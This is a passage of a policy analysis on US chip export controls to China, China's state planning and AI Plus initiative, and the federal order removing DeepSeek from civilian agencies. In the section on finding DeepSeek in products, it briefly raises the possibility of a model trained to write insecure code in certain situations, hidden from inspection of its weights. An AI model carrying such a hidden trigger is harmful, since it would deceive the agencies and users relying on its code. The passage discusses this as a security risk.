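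Allen's own institution, CSIS, has published some support for Thierer's worry. Its *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes progress on the controls' goals as limited and finds that they have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. But Sutter notes that Beijing adopted its plan for a complete domestic chip industry in 2014, years before the controls. Allen has the better account of DeepSeek itself, because the company's own chief executive said chips were what it lacked. One model can't settle Thierer's argument, which is about the longer run.

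Sutter doesn't decide whether the controls are working and offers no way to tell, such as an estimate of how many months they have delayed Chinese developers. Some of the necessary data is missing because BIS has not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022. Sutter suggests that Congress could demand these reports again and order a study of whether Chinese factories can make good chips in large numbers. These are among the most useful options in the report, because without such data lawmakers are relying on anecdotes like DeepSeek.

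### From the H20 to the H200

BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. (Sutter's table gives May, but a footnote in the report cites an Nvidia filing from April, and David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, also gives April.) The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. Sutter warned that this might conflict with the Constitution's ban on export taxes and with a law that forbids BIS to charge for licences.

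In December 2025 Trump made a larger concession, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, for a 25% payment. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the administration also wanted to allow, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia had designed a chip to meet the export limit in 2022, but this time BIS seemed to have set the limit to admit the MI325X.

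*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Huawei's likely 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s and the maximum imports the rule would allow at 900,000. Together they would give China more than three times the new computing power that Huawei could supply alone.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing, and the government collects its payment as a 25% import tariff before the chips go on to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) finds each part of this legally doubtful. The tariff law lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but these chips enter the country only because BIS requires the test. The charge may also be a forbidden licence fee or an unconstitutional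 tax on exports. Defenders can answer that the government collects it on imports, and that chips made in America would not be subject to it. CRS doesn't predict who would win, and it is unclear whether anyone could sue. Nvidia has little reason to, since it might lose the licences if it won.

For months the deal had almost no effect. On 24 February an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By then China's own import restrictions were a large part of the problem. In August China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach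 China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these sales. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

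This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Washington offered a chip far better than the H20, and Beijing turned away most of the supply to protect demand for Chinese chips. The earlier controls may have made Beijing more determined to do this, but partly lifting them did not change its policy.

### The rules and bills of autumn 2026

In November BIS introduced a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and other restricted countries to identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Sellers also need additional licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of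 AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get these licenses. The rule came as American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The rule partly replaces the Diffusion Rule. Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies gained between the two. The think tank FDD (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department had admitted in May that Chinese companies could buy advanced chips without a licence for over a year. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said that overseas branches of Chinese companies had needed licences since 2023.

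The Bureau of Industry and Security still leaves unlisted affiliates of listed companies outside the Entity List. In September 2025, days after Sutter's last revision, it published a rule that extended the list to these affiliates. It suspended the rule that November as part of a truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

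Congress has been moving toward tighter controls. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Sutter lists it as H.R. 2683, but describes it as a bill "to require remote access", which is nearly the opposite of what it does. Three other measures are close to joining the annual defence bill:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A House committee had approved a two-year ban in January, along with a power for Congress to review chip sales.
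- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in chips, to help it detect diversion.
- **The MATCH Act** would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

The last of the lawmakers who had to approve the three bills did so on 3 December 2026. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final defence bill. The H200 would remain available case by case.

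CRS does not appear to have revised R48642 to reflect any of this. The last version on its March 2026 list is dated 19 September 2025, and CRS has covered later events in other papers. Two of these, *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) and *China Primer* (2026), briefly discuss the H200 sales and refer readers to R48642 for more. As of August 2026, R48642 still described the H20 as the best chip Nvidia had permission to sell to China.

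## China's state planning and the removal of DeepSeek from federal systems, 2026

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy abroad, but their own government also partly determines what they build at home. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has two short papers on how that government plans, neither of which mentions DeepSeek. IF13204, from April 2026, covers the new five-year plan. IF10964, last updated in June, covers Made in China 2025, a set of plans from 2015 for ten manufacturing sectors. Karen M. Sutter, who wrote the chip report, signed the printed version of IF10964, and IF13204 repeats parts of it almost word for word.

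### How the plans work

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, after the Communist Party's Central Committee had done so. Both CRS papers date the plan 2025–2030, but it starts in 2026, because the previous plan ran from 2021 to 2025.

The plan sets priorities but leaves out most of the details. It informs narrower policies on industry, trade and investment, and guides the strategies of companies and of national and local governments. One of these policies, Made in China 2025, sets targets for the share of domestic demand that Chinese firms should meet between 2025 and 2030: more than 90% for agricultural machinery, 80% for electric vehicles and high-performance computers, and 70% for industrial robots.

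The Congressional Research Service paper on Made in China 2025 explains how the government pursues such targets. State "guidance funds" invest public money in Chinese companies, often in return for a stake or a board seat, and also pay for takeovers of foreign firms. The government also uses its purchasing power. In aerospace, where it is a major buyer, it presses foreign manufacturers to form joint ventures and transfer technology, usually to a state firm. Boeing and Airbus suppliers did this for the C919, a Chinese airliner. In medicine, purchasing rules fix prices, and the pressure on costs has encouraged foreign companies to move production to China. Once Chinese products are good enough, the government restricts foreign ones.

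Sutter reports mixed results. China produced about 29% of the world's manufacturing output in 2023, compared with 16% for the United States, and it leads in solar panels, electric vehicles and drones. It still trails in advanced logic chips and depends on foreign chipmaking equipment and industrial software. Sutter attributes China's gains to both government support and the size of its protected home market, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

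DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern well. A hedge fund reportedly paid for it, and it had no foreign partner to learn from. The closest match is what CRS calls "indigenous" innovation, which can mean acquiring foreign technology, adapting it and presenting the result as Chinese. If the American accusations of distillation are right, DeepSeek did something like this. But the agencies making those accusations say only that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which would not show that a state plan was behind it.

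### What CRS changed in June 2026

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) rewrote much of IF10964 between December 2024 and June 2026. Its comparison of the two versions shows a new section on China's advances and gaps, and discussion of the 15th Five-Year Plan in place of the 14th. Sutter also added American trade actions over Chinese shipbuilding and chips, and a law restricting some American investment abroad.

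The new version drops the old one's statement that almost 1,800 guidance funds tied to Made in China 2025 had set out to raise $1.5 trillion and had secured $627 billion by 2020. It also no longer calls the scale of China's effort "unprecedented". Perhaps Sutter thought the figures too old, but the new version still says the scale is "evident in the amount of state direction and support" without giving an amount. A lawmaker trying to judge whether American subsidies are large enough would want the figures, even if they were old.

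### AI in the plan, and AI Plus

IF13204 has a fourteen-row table of China's industrial priorities. The row for AI lists robotics, intelligent vehicles, drones, machinery and brain-computer interfaces. The table lists AI models in a different row, "digitalization", and only for industrial uses. Elsewhere in the paper, CRS writes that China wants to set up a global AI organisation and shape the world's AI regulations and technical standards. The paper contains little else about AI, and the text of IF10964 doesn't mention it.

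China already had a much more specific policy. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The initiative, known as "AI+" and usually written AI Plus in English, calls for AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% of the country to have adopted AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices" by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. IF13204 came out almost eight months after the document and doesn't name the initiative.

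Those targets may be less demanding than they sound. The passage that sets them doesn't define adoption or specify whether the percentage refers to people, companies or something else. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, connected cars and wearables. If buying a new phone counts as adoption, China could reach 70% without much change in how people work.

The support for open-source AI is more relevant to Congress. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects, and to recognise such work when assessing staff. It wants China to develop "internationally influential" projects and to help poorer countries build their own AI. It also promises long-term state funding and government purchasing, much as Sutter describes for other industries, and backs research into cheaper ways to train and run models.

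Sutter mentions open source as a way for technology to enter China, noting in IF10964 that Chinese firms belong to American-led open-source groups such as RISC-V, which develops a free chip design standard. AI Plus is about technology leaving China. A lawmaker who read only the two CRS papers would learn that China wants robots and self-sufficiency in chips, but could easily miss that it also wants foreigners to use its models.

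DeepSeek had published V3 and R1 more than six months before the State Council's policy, so the policy encouraged something that companies were already doing. It is good evidence that Beijing wants companies to do more of this, but not that Beijing planned DeepSeek's success.

Another Congressional Research Service paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025, R48555), covers China's rules for AI companies. China has no general AI law, but regulators have written separate rules for deepfakes, public generative AI services, and the labelling of AI-generated material. (CRS dates the labelling rule to March 2024, a year too early.) Some experts think these rules hold Chinese developers back, while others think they do little to protect the public and serve mainly as a signal for the industry to keep growing.

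R48555 mentions DeepSeek once, as an example of an innovative start-up that resulted from close ties between government and industry. CRS suggests that these ties, which include guidance funds for AI start-ups, might offset the burden of regulation. DeepSeek is an odd example, because its reported funding was private.

### From government phones to government systems

The questions for Congress in IF10964 include whether the state's growing role in Chinese companies "calls for treating PRC firms differently". American governments had already been treating DeepSeek differently for more than a year when Sutter updated the paper.

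Governments first restricted the DeepSeek app. After Texas, New York and Virginia restricted it by executive action, according to LexBlog, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices. By July 2025, the US Navy and NASA had taken steps to prohibit DeepSeek. FDD (2025) reported that Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic had issued bans or warnings about government use.

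| Measure | Stage | Whose systems | Which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1121 | Proposed in 2025 | Federal government devices | DeepSeek's app |
| S. 765 | Proposed in 2025 | Executive agencies | DeepSeek's app and successors from High-Flyer |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed in June 2025 | Federal agencies | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Defence law | Passed in December 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | DeepSeek |
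| Homeland Security order | Dated 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its models |

S. 765 covers DeepSeek's app and any later app or service from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The bill would probably not cover an American company that downloaded R1 and sold access to it.

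The No Adversarial AI Act would ban AI from federal agencies based on its country of origin. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee, opened a hearing on the subject by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its center, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. The bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Its House version, H.R. 4142, would have a federal council list AI from adversary countries within 60 days and update the list at least every 180 days, according to Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*. A developer could get off the list by certifying that its AI doesn't come from one of those countries, if the council agreed. The council could add new Chinese developers as they appeared, but it would have to work out where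 each model came from, which is difficult when developers build on one another's weights.

In December 2025, Congress passed a defence law that targeted DeepSeek in the national security systems of intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies had to wait for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to act.

### The Homeland Security order

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council would also keep the list under H.R. 4142. Anyone can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and secret information and can recommend a ban. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains.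 The first public order under the law was issued in September 2025 against the software company Acronis.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order, dated 24 July 2026. DHS made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the text at length.

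Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through online marketplaces and lists of approved products. They must also remove what they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence are exempt. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

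An agency that wants to keep a product has to apply in writing within 60 days of the order. It needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work, and can propose other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, decides. It is unclear from the notice whether the 60 days run from July, which would have made the deadline 22 September, four weeks before the order became public, or from publication, which would make it 19 December. Agencies could have received the order in July, but a contractor who first heard of it in October could not have helped with an application by the earlier date.

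DHS calls DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company" and bases its argument on the company's location rather than on a claim that the Chinese state controls it. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems, and federal employees might type something sensitive into the chatbot. Security researchers also found serious vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Whether DeepSeek copied American models doesn't affect whether it is safe for an agency to use, and the order doesn't cite the September advisory on distillation, which CISA co-wrote.

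China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies. Mao threatened no specific retaliation in her published remarks, though TechSpot called the response angry.

CRS published Chris Jaikaran's IF13336 within four days of the Federal Register notice, whereas Harris's paper on DeepSeek's models came out more than five months after R1. The free notice from Targeted News Service reproduces only the title of Jaikaran's paper and the start of its first sentence. The title, *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies*, is broader than the DHS order, which banned only DeepSeek and would not prevent an agency from replacing it with Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen.

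### Finding DeepSeek in other companies' products

Most of the dangers DHS describes come from DeepSeek's own app and servers, not from downloaded copies of its models. DHS makes one argument that also applies to those copies, which is that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

That is possible, but it's a weaker argument than the one about servers. Weights are numbers, so ordinary malware is more likely to be in the code that comes with them, which an agency can inspect. Hidden behavior is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and nobody can reliably detect this by examining 671 billion parameters. However, the security research that Bot Mutiny describes concerns the app, and DHS offers no example of a DeepSeek model behaving this way. A ban on the app was easy to justify, while the ban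 on local copies is a reasonable precaution for agencies that have good alternatives.

The order is also much harder to carry out. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies products that other companies have built on DeepSeek as the main difficulty. A software company could download R1, adapt it to summarise legal documents, run it in a data center in Virginia and sell it to an agency under its own brand. The contract wouldn't mention DeepSeek, and the agency's network logs would show traffic only to Virginia. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic for data leaving their systems until they have removed everything. This would help to catch someone using the chatbot, but the legal tool would look like any other American service.

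Agencies therefore have to ask their suppliers whether they use DeepSeek, and those suppliers may have to ask their own suppliers. The 2018 law works best against a company that sells its products, because sales leave invoices. DeepSeek's weights are free, so a programmer can download them without an invoice and without telling anyone.

The Acronis order had already caused confusion about how far such questions should go. Contractors have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use a banned product, but they have to guess what counts as "use", according to the National Law Review. DeepSeek makes this worse. On the ordinary meaning of its words, the DeepSeek order could cover a product if a company's programmers wrote some of its code with help from a DeepSeek model, because they may have developed it "using DeepSeek implementations". The order could also cover the small models DeepSeek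 made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, even though they contain no part of R1. Agencies that read the order differently will remove different things.

### What Congress may do next

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 is about the same problem in the private sector. The Republican chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and a second committee found that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

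They recommend keeping Chinese models out of work on federal contracts and out of sensitive infrastructure, which would go well beyond the DHS order. A contractor could no longer use Qwen for a government project even if the finished product contained no AI. The government would have the same trouble finding the models, but in many more places. But if removal does take years, waiting will make it harder.

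The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, which may matter more than the bans. Companies are choosing Chinese models for their price and flexibility, so a ban without a good substitute would raise these companies' costs. It would also do nothing about adoption in other countries, where China hopes to spread its models through AI Plus.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require the government to report to Congress on China's advanced AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then once a year for three years. The reports would include the number of AI chips that Chinese manufacturers made in the past year and expect to make in the next. They would also identify the factories, assess the software that developers need to use the chips, and describe how widely other countries, including the United States, use the chips.

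The bill goes further than the single study of Chinese chip factories that Sutter suggested in the chip report. Lawmakers now have to judge from outside estimates whether Chinese production is growing fast enough to replace the chips that the United States won't sell. A yearly count would show them this, but not what China would have produced without export controls.
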